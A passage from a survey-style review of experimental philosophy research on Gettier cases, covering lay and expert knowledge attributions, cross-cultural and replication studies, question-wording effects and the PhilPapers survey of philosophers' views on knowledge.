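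Turri's fairest test presented the same story either on one screen or across three. While Grace is in the shower, passing construction traffic shakes her pen off the coffee table. It also shakes loose another pen, hidden in the light fixture for years, which lands on the table. On one screen, 48 per cent of participants said that Grace knew there was a pen on the table, compared with 29 per cent on three screens. With fewer than 30 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant, but it was when Turri took participants' confidence into account. Splitting the story into stages probably makes people less willing to attribute knowledge, but it is unlikely to fully explain the very low figures for Robert and Zach.

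At the time, Turri thought the three stages helped lay people judge the cases competently. Asking about the coin on every screen may instead have made them dwell on the point in the story when Robert's belief seemed false.

### Failed threats and replaced diamonds

In a 2015 experiment by Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw, people read one of seven versions of a story about another Emma, who buys a stone from a diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves the shop. Turri (2017), in *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases*, summarises the results. Two versions were controls, in which she simply walks out with either a diamond or a fake. The other five were all Gettier cases by one philosopher's standard or another:

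| What happens before Emma leaves | Share who said she knew she had a diamond in her pocket |
|---|---|
| A thief tries to steal her diamond and fails | Over 80% |
| A thief steals her diamond, and someone slips another into her pocket | In between |
| A thief steals her diamond, but her grandmother once sewed one into the pocket | In between |
| A thief steals her fake stone, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | In between |
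| A thief steals her fake stone, but her grandmother once sewed a diamond into the pocket | Under 20% |

When the theft failed, people attributed knowledge about as often as in the control with a real diamond, though a much larger replication in 2024 found a difference. In the last version, they attributed knowledge about as rarely as when Emma had only a fake.

Judgments seem to have depended on whether Emma originally had a real diamond, whether the thief succeeded, and how similar the replacement was. These factors explain much of the earlier disagreement. Peter and Katie both started with the real object, and an identical one replaced it in the same place. Robert also started with a real coin, but the other coin was inside a fireplace, while Zach never saw a zebra.

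The case of Henry and the fake barns is like the failed theft, because the fakes could have misled him but did not. Turri reports a study in which Sarah's son asks whether the building she is looking at is a barn. When the other barns nearby were fakes, 83 per cent of participants said that she knows it is a barn and should tell him so. When the others were real but cheap barns, 94 per cent did. In other experiments, nearby fakes made people somewhat less inclined to attribute knowledge, but most still did. These results count against Goldman's expectation that people would be strongly inclined to say that Henry does not know.

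It is less clear why people think Peter still knows after the burglary. Nagel and colleagues suggested that some readers might be answering about the start of the story, when he did know. Turri had tested a similar possibility by asking specifically what Katie knew as she was finishing her shower, and 65 per cent still attributed knowledge to her. Starmans and Friedman suggest that people may look for luck in how someone forms a belief but not in what happens afterwards. That would explain why people are less willing to attribute knowledge when a coin is misread than when it is stolen, though Starmans and Friedman doubt that anyone could miss the luck in Katie's story.

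### What people remember reading

All of these experiments asked participants directly about knowledge. Powell, Horne and colleagues (2013), in *Justified true belief triggers false recall of “knowing”*, used a memory test instead. Participants read stories in which a character "thought" that something was true, and later tried to recall the text. Some misremembered "thought" as "knew", which suggests that they had judged, without being asked, that the character knew it.

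Turri counts the results as further support for the finding that people tend to attribute knowledge when the evidence is authentic. A later paper by the same team, *A Bayesian framework for knowledge attribution* (2015), found that people did not treat cases involving counterfeit objects as knowledge, but did when someone had deliberately replaced the evidence. This result fits the difference between Corey's worn coin and Peter's watch, and it can't be due to the answer options, since participants were given none. But a slip of memory is only indirect evidence, because someone who writes "knew" may mean only that the character turned out to be right.

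### The wording of the question

One story allows a comparison of different questions. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. But her Buick was recently stolen, and she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich introduced the story in 2001, and Simon Cullen used it again in 2010. Ziółkowski later gave it to native English speakers online (*Folk Knowledge Attributions and the Protagonist Projection Hypothesis*).

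| Study | Answers on offer | Denied that Bob knows |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues, Western students | "Really knows" or "only believes" | 74% |
| Cullen | "Really knows" or "only believes" | 71% |
| Cullen | "Knows" or "does not know" | 58% |
| Nagel and colleagues, first step | Yes, no or unclear | 38% |
| Nagel and colleagues, both steps | As above, then "knows" or "feels like" he knows but doesn't | 59% |
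| Ziółkowski, second question | "Really knows" or "thinks he knows" but doesn't | 75% |

The participants differed too, so not all of this variation comes from the wording. But Cullen's two figures, which come from the same study, suggest that contrasting "really knows" with "only believes" makes people stricter. This makes Starmans and Friedman's results more impressive, because most of their participants said "really knows" even with the stricter wording. The wording also seems to matter less when people find the case clear. When Turri replaced "only thinks he knows" with "only believes" in Robert's story, the share attributing knowledge rose from 11 to 19 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

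### Taking the character's point of view

The loose use of "know" that worries Nagel and colleagues is called protagonist projection, which means answering from the point of view of the character in the story. In an experiment by Buckwalter, participants read that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two doctors proved that bacteria do. When asked what "knew" meant there, only 9 per cent chose "everyone really did know". The rest took it to mean that everyone thought they knew. If people do the same with Gettier cases, those who say "Peter knows" may mean only that Peter would say he knows.

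Ziółkowski tested this with 805 participants and five stories: Peter's watch, Katie's pen, Jill's car, a version of the fake-barn case that uses houses, and a father who happens to pick the only working thermometer from a box of broken ones. Participants first rated on a seven-point scale whether the character knew. They then chose whether the character "really knows" or "thinks he knows" but doesn't.

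Of the participants who had attributed knowledge in the Gettier versions, 35 per cent took it back. The share was less than a third for the watch, the pen and the thermometer, 38 per cent for the fake houses, and 64 per cent for Jill's car. Projection might therefore explain most of the attributions in the car story, but not most of those in the others.

Even these figures may exaggerate the role of projection. In the controls for the car and the fake houses, more than a quarter of those who had attributed knowledge also took it back. For the car, the control question was whether Bob knew that Jill had driven a Buick for many years, which he obviously did. Ziółkowski concludes that the second question may not measure projection accurately. Some people may take being asked again as a hint to change their answer.

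Starmans and Friedman's false-belief versions provide separate evidence against projection as a general explanation. Peter is equally sure that his watch is on the table whether the burglar leaves another watch or a dollar bill. If participants were answering from his perspective, they should have said that he knew in both versions, but the share who said so fell from 72 per cent in the watch version to 11 per cent in the dollar-bill version.

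### The clock, the hospital and the order of the stories

*Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2018) compared two cases that both involve misleading evidence. In one, Wanda reads the right time from a stopped station clock. In the other, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, has not come home. He phones a hospital and learns that a patient with her name is there after a car crash. The patient is someone else, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital.

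Among 298 Americans who answered a plain yes-or-no question, 76 per cent denied that Paul knew and 35 per cent denied that Wanda did. On a second question, similar to the one Nagel and colleagues used but put to everyone, the figures were 85 and 63 per cent. In another sample of 303, the gap on the plain question was smaller but still large, with 74 per cent denying that Paul knew and 43 per cent denying that Wanda did.

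Most people who answered the plain question thought Wanda knew. This fits poorly with Starmans and Friedman's rule, because a broken clock is one of their own examples of apparent evidence. It also fits poorly with the explanation based on Emma's diamonds, since Wanda never had a working clock in front of her.

The two stories differ in ways that may matter to knowledge, although Machery and colleagues regard the differences as irrelevant. Paul has a false belief about where his wife is and rushes to the wrong hospital because of it, whereas Wanda is wrong only about the clock and would still catch her train. Machery and colleagues themselves suggest that Paul's mistake may be easier to notice.

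Machery and colleagues also found that the order of the stories matters. Half of their participants first read about a customer who mistakes a fake diamond for a real one. This reduced denials of knowledge in the next story, a Gettier case, from 62 to 50 per cent on the plain question and from 79 to 69 per cent on the second question. Reading first about a man who clearly knows that a table is red, because he sees it in good light, had no such effect. Machery and colleagues think the false-belief story makes people pay more attention to truth, so the next character, whose belief is at least true, seems more like someone who knows.

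The effect of order is too small to explain why 72 per cent attributed knowledge to Peter and 11 per cent to Robert. It also can't explain Nagel and colleagues' results, because their students read several stories about false beliefs, which should have made them more willing to attribute knowledge in the Gettier cases, not less.

Machery and colleagues conclude that philosophers should suspend judgment about whether the people in Gettier cases know. They concede that the effect of order is small, but note that it adds to the effect of the story. This is a good reason not to rely on a single case, but a weaker reason for suspending judgment about all of them. If most people deny knowledge in a case regardless of the order and wording, as they did with Paul, its sensitivity to either is a weak objection.

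### Small samples and a mixed category

The experiment with Corey's coin is good evidence that misreading the date makes people less willing to attribute knowledge, because the two versions of the story are almost identical. A single experiment is a much less reliable guide to how common a judgment is. Turri's figure of 57 per cent for Katie came from 28 people, so its margin of error is about 18 percentage points. When he described the burglar's pen without calling it "identical", only 41 per cent of another 22 people attributed knowledge.

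Small samples also make it risky to conclude that two versions get the same response. An experiment needs about 95 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference like the one between 72 and 88 per cent, but Starmans and Friedman had about 50. Most participants were North American students or online workers, so these studies alone cannot establish how people elsewhere would answer.

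In his 2017 review, Turri calls "Gettier case" a "theoretically useless category" because people attribute knowledge in some Gettier cases more than 80 per cent of the time and in others less than 20 per cent. He wants researchers to drop the label and study the factors that change people's judgments, such as ability, luck and deception. In his 2013 paper he had raised the worry that lay people cannot judge the cases competently, but in the review he dismisses it as "self-flattering".

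He is right that knowing only that a story is a Gettier case doesn't let us predict whether most people will say the character knows. But the category is still useful for testing the JTB account, which implies that the character knows in every such case. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute the account, so the cases don't need to have anything else in common. Nagel and colleagues note that both sides of their dispute accept that lay people deny knowledge in some Gettier cases. Even Starmans and Friedman's participants mostly denied that Corey knew what was in his piggy bank when he had misread the coin.

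## Studies across cultures and laboratories

Researchers have also presented Gettier cases to people from different cultures to find out whether only some cultures judge that the character lacks knowledge. The first comparison suggested that this was so. Later studies mostly suggest that the judgment is shared across cultures, though they also show that people's answers depend heavily on the story.

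### Bob and Jill in New Jersey

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich made the first of these comparisons in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They gave undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey the story of Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, and asked whether he "really knows" or "only believes" this.

| Students' background | Number of students | Share who said Bob really knows |
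|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

Weinberg and his co-authors had expected the East Asian students to differ because the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had argued that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. A Gettier case looks much like an ordinary case of knowledge but has an odd causal history, so East Asians might be more willing to count it as knowledge. The researchers had made no such prediction for the South Asian students, whose answers they had set aside and analysed only after seeing the East Asian result.

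Both differences were too large to be easily explained by chance. The Asian students were also not simply more willing to say "knows". In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, although he is unaware of this. Among East Asian students, 12 per cent said that Charles really knows the temperature, compared with 32 per cent of Western students. Almost nobody in any group attributed knowledge to a man who correctly predicts a coin toss from a "special feeling".

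The two groups of 23 were very small, so the margin of error on each figure is about 20 percentage points. The study also had no matched control for Bob's story, so the groups may have disagreed about something other than the luck. All the students attended the same American university, so their answers are weak evidence about people who live in Asia. Weinberg and colleagues called their results preliminary but used them to question philosophers' reliance on intuitions, and the paper became famous.

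### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies did not find the cultural difference again. Hamid Seyedsayamdost reported in 2015 that he could not reproduce it. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan gave the same story, word for word, to an East Asian group about two and a half times as large as the original one and also found no difference from Westerners. Nagel and colleagues found no ethnic difference among their Canadian students. Turri tried his three-stage stories on people in India, and most of them denied that the character had knowledge, as his American participants had.

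A comparison with about 60 people in each group would probably detect a gap of 30 percentage points, like the one in the Rutgers study, but could easily miss a gap of 10. Kim and Yuan argue in *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US* that people in different cultures largely agree about when someone knows something. This view is suitably cautious because it allows for small differences.

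History also provides some weak evidence. Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, notes that both Western and Eastern philosophers have relied on intuitive reactions to cases for centuries. Dharmottara, for example, expected his readers to agree that the thirsty travellers who saw a mirage did not know there was water. Gaṅgeśa, on Das's reading, judged similar cases differently. But Dharmottara's example would have been a poor choice if most people in India had found it obvious that the travellers knew.

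### From four countries to twenty-three

Stephen Stich, who co-wrote the Rutgers study, later helped test its conclusion on a larger scale. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, studied people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, who speak quite different languages. In all four groups, participants did not judge some justified true beliefs to be knowledge. They suggest that this judgment reflects a "core folk epistemology", a basic, innate understanding of knowledge that all humans share.

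The four groups agreed for at least some ways of asking the question, but not for all of them. Americans' answers also vary with the question and the story, as they did for Paul's wife in hospital and Wanda's stopped clock. Still, all four groups deny knowledge in some Gettier cases, which counts against the view that only Western philosophers see a gap between justified true belief and knowledge.

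The same research group went further in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), which covers 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and 17 languages. The group also looked at gender, personality and how reflectively people tend to think. Reflection was worth including because critics of the Rutgers study had objected that only judgments people make after some thought, not quick answers, should count as evidence.

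Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Registered Replication Report* that most cross-cultural studies lacked closely matched controls. Participants attributed knowledge less often in the Gettier cases than in clear cases of knowledge, but the clear cases were separate stories about other people, so luck was not the only difference.

This problem affects the comparison between countries less, because participants in each country read translations of the same stories. These studies are therefore better evidence that people agree about certain stories than that they are responding to luck. They are even weaker evidence that the judgment is innate. People everywhere need to work out whom they can rely on, and someone who was right by luck may well be wrong next time. That common experience could lead people in Brazil and Japan to similar judgments even if they were not born with them.

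### India and the United States

Starmans and Friedman had found that people attribute knowledge less often when the evidence is only apparent, like Corey's worn coin, than when it is authentic. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey ran three experiments to see how robust this effect is.

One explanation for the effect is that people consider a belief based on a worn coin less justified. If so, the effect would not threaten the JTB account. The experiments provide some evidence that the effect remains when researchers take people's judgments of justification into account.

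But some results do not fit an effect that is the same in India and the United States. They count against the strongest version of universality, on which culture makes no difference to such judgments. They do not support the earlier claim that Indians and Americans have opposite intuitions about Gettier cases, because people in both countries could deny knowledge in some Gettier cases while giving different weight to the quality of the evidence.

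### A squirrel, a building and a diamond

Hall and colleagues combined a large international sample with matched controls. They started from an experiment by Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, published in the same 2015 paper as the story of Emma and the thief. In the experiment's story, an ecologist called Darrel correctly identifies an animal as a red speckled ground squirrel, although it is the only one among many animals of an almost identical species. Turri and his co-authors compared 98 people's answers and found no significant difference between this version and one that never mentions the other species.

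The replication took place between 2019 and 2021. Teams of psychology students collected the data in 19 countries and territories, partly as training in research. The organisers submitted their methods to a journal before they began, and predicted no difference either.

They used three stories:

- **Darrel** and his squirrel.
- **Gerald**, who sees a real building in an area full of fakes, as in Goldman's story about Henry and the barns.
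- **Emma**, who tries on a necklace with a real diamond from a tray of fakes, as in Nagel and colleagues' experiment.

Each story had three closely matched versions. In the ordinary version, nothing threatens the character's belief; in the Gettier version, there are lookalikes nearby; and in the false-belief version, the character sees a lookalike. Every participant read all three stories, each in a different version.

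Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("believes") to 100 ("knows"). Most chose a point near one end, which suggests that people think of knowledge as something one either has or lacks. The researchers therefore counted scores of 60 or more as attributing knowledge and scores of 40 or less as denying it, and dropped the scores in between, which made up only about 3 per cent of the answers.

| Story | Ordinary version | Gettier version | False-belief version |
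|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 56.6% | 42.7% | 17.9% |

In every story, participants attributed knowledge less often in the Gettier version than in the ordinary one, but more often than in the false-belief version. The pattern was similar when participants chose between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", and among those who read Darrel's story first, before the other stories could influence them.

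According to the paper's abstract, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. Participants attributed knowledge 56.6% of the time in the ordinary versions and 42.7% of the time in the Gettier versions, so the odds were about 1.30 and 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.75. The reported 1.86 comes from a statistical model that also takes account of the story and of participants' age, gender, education and pay. The ratio of the rates themselves is only about 1.3, which means that for every four people who attributed knowledge in the ordinary versions, about three did so in the Gettier versions.

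### Is it the luck?

Because the versions were matched, the difference is hard to explain by anything except the lookalikes. For example, about 93 per cent of participants called the belief reasonable in the Gettier versions, compared with 95 per cent in the ordinary versions.

Emma's story also avoids a problem in Nagel and colleagues' experiment, because all three versions now mentioned that she could not tell a diamond from a fake. Even in the ordinary version, only 35 per cent of people said that Emma knew, but this fell to 18 per cent when the tray contained fakes. Mentioning a possible mistake therefore explains some of the reluctance to say that she knows, but the actual fakes also matter.

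Hall and colleagues also asked whether the character was right because of ability or because of luck. In the Gettier versions, 66 per cent of answers were "luck", compared with 45 per cent in the ordinary versions. Those who answered "luck" were much less likely to attribute knowledge. But the difference between the two versions was about the same whichever answer people gave:

| Participant's explanation | Attributed knowledge, ordinary version | Attributed knowledge, Gettier version |
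|---|---|---|
| Luck | 38% | 31% |
| Ability | 73% | 66% |

The researchers conclude that people's tendency to deny knowledge in Gettier cases did not depend on their seeing the belief as lucky, but this may be too quick. Within each row the gap is 7 percentage points, about half the overall gap of 14. The other half seems to arise because more people answered "luck" in the Gettier versions, and people who answered "luck" attributed knowledge less often. This fits the idea that perceived luck is part of the explanation but doesn't prove it, since some participants may have decided first that the character did not know and then called the success lucky.

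### Who was in the sample

The researchers excluded 49 per cent of the 9,440 people who completed the survey. The most common reason was a wrong or missing answer to at least one of three simple questions about the stories, such as whether Darrel was looking at a squirrel or a prairie dog. This rule is reasonable, since someone who thinks Darrel saw a prairie dog will deny that he knows it was a squirrel, but only because they think his belief is false.

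Losing half the sample is still a serious limitation, because people who follow such stories easily may judge them differently from people who don't. It is less worrying because the results were similar when the researchers excluded only answers about the story a person had misunderstood. Machery and colleagues' two cross-cultural studies also had high exclusion rates (21 and 47 per cent), so the problem may lie more in the stories than in these participants.

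The remaining 4,826 people were mostly young and educated, with an average age of 25. About 71 per cent were women and 70 per cent identified as white. More educated participants attributed knowledge slightly less often, with four extra years of education lowering the odds by less than a tenth. The Rutgers group had also reported large differences between people with and without a college education on other stories about knowledge. This result gives that finding little support, but the sample had too few less educated people to be a strong test of it.

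The participants were also spread unevenly across the study's nineteen countries and territories. Almost a third were in the United States and another 16 per cent were in Germany, while Taiwan and Singapore together provided about 3 per cent. There were no sites in South Asia, Africa or Latin America, so the study cannot settle whether Indian and American judgments differ.

Hall and colleagues report that the results were consistent across sites. Their model, however, allowed sites to differ only in how often people attributed knowledge overall, not in how much the lookalikes mattered. The consistency is therefore good evidence that participants at different sites were about equally willing to say "knows", but weaker evidence that they reacted to the lookalikes in the same way. Many of the sites were too small to test the effect of the lookalikes separately.

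### Did the original result replicate?

Buckwalter, one of the original experimenters, and Ori Friedman published a comment arguing that the replication had succeeded. They said the rates at which people attributed knowledge were "basically the same" as in 2015, and that Hall and colleagues had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. They also thought researchers should study specific kinds of luck and why each matters, rather than ask a vague question about Gettier cases in general.

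Several members of the replication team replied that they had decided in advance to test whether the ordinary and Gettier versions differed, and that they found a difference where the original study had not. They considered the original experiment inconclusive because its results were compatible with a large difference, no difference, or even a small one in the opposite direction. They also denied claiming that people in general refuse to attribute knowledge to someone who is right by luck. The paper itself states that such judgments were "by no means common" and calls the theoretical importance of the effect debatable.

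The two sides disagree much less about the numbers than about how to describe them. The original odds ratio was 2.00, close to the new figure of 1.86, so Buckwalter and Friedman are right that the earlier estimate held up. But the new results contradict the conclusion of Turri and his co-authors that a failed threat does not significantly affect whether people see a belief as knowledge. Among people who read Darrel's story first, 72 per cent attributed knowledge in the ordinary version and 59 per cent in the Gettier version. An experiment with 98 people would miss a difference of that size more than half the time.

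Buckwalter and Friedman's other point is harder to dismiss. The replication team replied that researchers should establish that an effect exists before looking for its causes. That is reasonable, but all three of the team's stories are about lookalikes, so the results do not show how people in the 19 countries would judge Peter's replaced watch or Smith's ten coins.

### How much depends on the story

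Adding lookalikes to a story lowered the share of people who attributed knowledge by 11 to 17 percentage points. Changing the story made a much larger difference. In the Gettier versions, 60 per cent thought that Darrel knew and 18 per cent thought that Emma did, although both pick out the one real thing among many lookalikes. More people attributed knowledge to Darrel surrounded by lookalikes than to Emma in a shop without them.

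One likely reason is expertise. Darrel is an ecologist, while Emma cannot tell a diamond from an imitation. Two of the researchers, Larkin and Andreychik, tested this with an additional story and found that participants attributed knowledge more often to experts than to novices. Hall and colleagues suggest that familiarity may also matter, since most people have been shopping and can think of ways Emma could have checked the stone, but few know how Darrel could have checked the squirrel. In a related experiment, people were more likely to attribute success to luck when the successful person was a woman. This might also lower Emma's figures, though it is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap by itself.

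A defender of the JTB account might say that Emma's belief is less justified than Darrel's. In the Gettier versions, 89 per cent of participants called her belief reasonable and 96 per cent called his reasonable, a small difference in the direction the defender would predict. But a belief can be reasonable without being justified well enough for knowledge, so the question about reasonableness may not have shown whether participants thought each belief met that higher standard. Comparing Darrel with Emma therefore gives weaker evidence against the JTB account than comparing two versions of the same story, where the character's expertise stays the same.

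Across the countries studied so far, people seem less inclined to attribute knowledge in at least some Gettier cases than in ordinary ones, but they do not share a firm verdict on Gettier cases as a group. In the 2024 study, 43 per cent of answers denied knowledge even in the ordinary versions. No cultural difference in the later studies has been shown to be as large as the difference between the Darrel and Emma cases.

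This also suggests another explanation for the Rutgers result, if it was not chance. Readers have to accept that Buicks and Pontiacs are both American cars to see that Bob's belief is true, and notice that Jill could have bought a Toyota to see that it is true by luck. Students who knew different things about cars might have given different answers even if they understood knowledge in the same way.

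## Philosophers, other academics and the weight of intuitions

The participants in these experiments, most of whom had little training in philosophy, agreed with philosophers about some Gettier cases and disagreed about others. Where they disagreed, philosophers may be noticing something that untrained people miss, or they may have come to use the word "know" in their own way. Comparing philosophers' answers with other people's provides some evidence about which explanation is right. How much this matters depends on whether theories of knowledge should have to fit intuitions, the immediate judgments people make about cases.

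### Academics in seven disciplines

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, respond to awkward experimental results by pointing out that lay people have no training in judging thought experiments. In *Expert or Esoteric?* (2020), Starmans and Friedman examined this response by asking academics in other fields, who are also highly educated and pursue knowledge for a living. If those qualities improve people's judgments about knowledge, these academics should answer like philosophers.

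Across two studies, they compared 1,581 academics from seven disciplines with 204 philosophers and 336 lay people. The stories included ordinary true beliefs, false beliefs and Gettier cases. Philosophers stood out from everyone else:

- Other academics and lay people attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases, but philosophers did not.
- A reminder that the character could be wrong made other academics and lay people much less likely to attribute knowledge. It had no effect on philosophers.
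- Other academics were more reluctant to attribute knowledge overall than either philosophers or lay people.

Starmans and Friedman conclude that academics and lay people share a similar concept of knowledge and that philosophers have a substantially different one.

Their results count against the idea that any well-educated person who is used to careful thinking would agree with philosophers. It is less clear that philosophers have a different concept of knowledge. Two people can mean the same thing by "tree" and still disagree about a banana plant if only one of them knows it has no wood. Philosophers also study Gettier's paper as students, so many of them probably recognised the stories and remembered the standard answer.

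Reminding people that a character could be wrong doesn't change anything in the story, so a fallibilist may say that philosophers were right to ignore the reminder. But contextualists think the standard for saying "she knows" rises when speakers have possible mistakes in mind, so a person could correctly say "she knows" before the reminder and "she doesn't know" after it. In a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 55 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards contextualism (*Survey Results*).

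### Ho's reply

In a short reply, *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, Ho points to the stories about false beliefs. None of the philosophers in the study attributed knowledge to a character whose belief was false, but 52 per cent of lay people and 29 per cent of other academics did. The 29 per cent is high given that only 39 per cent of other academics attributed knowledge when the belief was justified and true in the ordinary way.

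Other academics were also closer to lay people than to philosophers on whether knowledge requires truth, yet nobody concludes from this that philosophers have an eccentric concept of knowledge. Starmans and Friedman accept that knowledge requires truth. They suggest that people who say a mistaken character "knows" do not mean it literally, and would prefer to say that she "only thinks she knows" if they could. Ho takes this as evidence that philosophical reflection can clear up confusion about a concept, and asks why it could not do the same for Gettier cases.

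The comparison is a good one, but it does not show that philosophers discovered something other people had missed. In Starmans and Friedman's 2012 experiment, where participants could answer "only thinks", few attributed knowledge to Peter when his belief was false. Most lay people therefore seem to accept that knowledge requires truth, and philosophers may simply be more careful with the word "know" when answering a questionnaire. Loose use of the word also makes the lay figures for Gettier cases harder to interpret. According to Ho, non-philosophers were only slightly more likely to attribute knowledge in Gettier cases than when the belief was false.

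Ho thinks that reflection is useful but fallible. When the evidence is authentic, as in the story of Peter's watch, lay people attribute knowledge, and a growing number of philosophers now agree with them. Ho thinks that philosophers were probably wrong about those cases and right about cases like the worn coin.

The philosopher Brian Leiter was not surprised by the original finding. In *Is the philosopher's concept of knowledge an outlier?* (Leiter Reports, 2020), he asks what work philosophers would be doing if their concept just matched the ordinary one. The question is fair for philosophers who want to improve on ordinary thinking, much as physicists use "force" in their own sense without objection. But philosophers who reject a definition of knowledge because it conflicts with what people would ordinarily say cannot also expect their concept to differ from the ordinary one.

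### Epistemologists and fake barns

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared lay people with experts in epistemology. They argued that anyone who wants to rely on expert intuitions has to show that experts and lay people judge differently, that the experts judge better, and that the experts' judgments match what philosophers generally accept.

Their two experiments gave some support to the first two claims. In a story about a coin toss, 34 per cent of lay people agreed that a little girl knew the outcome, compared with 4 per cent of experts. Horvath and Wiegmann then gave each of 178 other lay people one of six versions of the story, and 36 per cent agreed. So a substantial minority of lay people seem willing to say that someone knows how a coin landed, a standard example of something people can only guess.

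The experiments counted against the third claim. According to textbooks, epistemologists broadly agree that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn. But when Horvath and Wiegmann gave experts two stories with the same structure, one about a sculpture and one about banknotes, the experts tended to say that the character did know. J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd found much the same in a similar comparison, although their experts were less inclined than lay people to attribute knowledge.

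If epistemologists had just learned to repeat the textbook answer, we would expect them to deny knowledge in these stories too. Perhaps they did not recognise the fake-barn case when the story was about something else. If so, their own reactions differ from the verdict their profession has taught for decades. This is another reason to give the case little weight against the JTB account.

### What philosophers believe

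The 2020 PhilPapers survey covered theories rather than cases. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest with publications in English, and about 23 per cent completed it. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each view.

| Question | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of knowledge (1,025 respondents) | Justified true belief | 23.6% |
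| | Another analysis | 32.2% |
| | No analysis | 30.6% |
| Justification (950 respondents) | Reliabilism | 33.6% |
| | Other foundationalism | 25.2% |
| | Coherentism | 23.7% |
| | Infinitism | 2.0% |

Nearly a quarter of respondents favoured the account that Gettier is supposed to have refuted. It may be the most popular single analysis of knowledge, because the answer "another analysis" covers all its rivals. A rival such as Sosa's ability theory would need almost three quarters of the people who chose that answer to overtake it.

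The survey did not ask about Smith, so its result does not mean that a quarter of philosophers think he knows. Some may agree with Gettier that Smith lacks knowledge but use "justified" in a stronger sense, by which Smith is not justified and the case does not refute the JTB account. Others may agree with Weatherson that a simple theory can outweigh an intuition, or with McGinn that the account works well enough for most purposes.

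Just over half of PhilPapers respondents chose only reliabilism or only another kind of foundationalism as their view of justification. Reliabilists are also foundationalists in the broad sense, so the most popular answer to the trilemma is that chains of reasons can stop somewhere acceptable. Only 19 people accepted or leaned towards infinitism, and about one in ten respondents was undecided.

The organisers asked about the external world, though not about whether any belief is justified. Four fifths of respondents favoured non-sceptical realism, the view that there is an external world and people can know about it, and only 5 per cent favoured scepticism. They agreed much less about how to answer the sceptic. The two most popular responses, a pragmatic one and an appeal to the best explanation, each had less than a quarter of the support. Similarly, most philosophers agree that Smith does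 not know in Gettier cases, but they disagree about why.

### What a count of opinions can show

A survey like this can correct false claims about what philosophers believe, such as that nobody accepts the JTB account any more, and repeated surveys can show which views are gaining support. Even so, the figures are approximate. More than three quarters of the invited philosophers did not complete the survey, and their views may differ from those of the philosophers who did. The organisers also assigned the questions about knowledge and justification to only a random sixth of participants, so most of the answers came from people who had volunteered to answer extra questions. About four fifths of all participants described themselves as analytic philosophers, the tradition that produced most of the work on Gettier.

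A count of opinions cannot establish which theory is true. The organisers explicitly avoid claiming that popular views are more likely to be correct, because it is not clear that philosophers' opinions converge on the truth. Philosophers also read the same papers and often have the same teachers, so their opinions are not independent of one another.

Opinions can still be indirect evidence if one knows why people hold them. If many philosophers had tried to defend coherentism and given it up because of the isolation objection, that would suggest the objection is strong. But the survey cannot distinguish such philosophers from those who never seriously considered coherentism, and either way the objection itself is better evidence than the number of people it persuaded.

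### The argument from variation

Experiments on cases bear on theories of knowledge more directly, because philosophers use judgments about cases to refute theories. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that cultural differences in these judgments would undermine important projects in epistemology, as *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* recounts. Their argument can be stated more generally:

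1. Philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence for and against theories.
2. These intuitions vary with things that are irrelevant to whether the character knows, such as the participant's culture or the order of the stories.
3. Intuitions that vary in this way are poor evidence.
4. So philosophers rely on poor evidence.

Later studies did not find the large cultural difference that prompted the argument, but the order of the stories and the wording of the question do affect people's answers. Differences between stories are harder to classify, because if people judge Peter and Robert differently on the grounds that a coin in a fireplace is a poor replacement for a stolen one, they may be responding to something that matters to knowledge.

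The third premise is too simple. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, describe a population split into two equal groups. If everyone in one group and 70 per cent of the other answer "yes", the groups differ by 30 percentage points, but 85 per cent of the whole population still agree. If 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other answer "yes", the groups hardly differ, but half of the population must be wrong.

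The relevant measure is therefore how much disagreement remains when the groups are combined. On Machery and colleagues' second question, for example, an average of 74 per cent denied that the character had knowledge across the stories of Paul's missing wife and Wanda's stopped clock. Hawke and Schoonen think this is a reason to be a little less confident in the usual verdict, but not to give it up.

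Even when 85 per cent of people agree, they could be wrong. Hawke and Schoonen reply that people's everyday judgments about who knows what are generally reliable, so widespread agreement about an ordinary situation is probably correct unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Edouard Machery, the critic they mainly address, accepts that everyday judgments are generally reliable, though a more thorough sceptic would not.

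### Does training improve judgment?

Another reply to the argument from variation, known as the expertise defence, is that untrained people's intuitions are the wrong evidence. Its proponents argue that people should trust philosophers' judgments about Gettier cases more than a student's, just as they trust a radiologist's reading of an X-ray more than their own.

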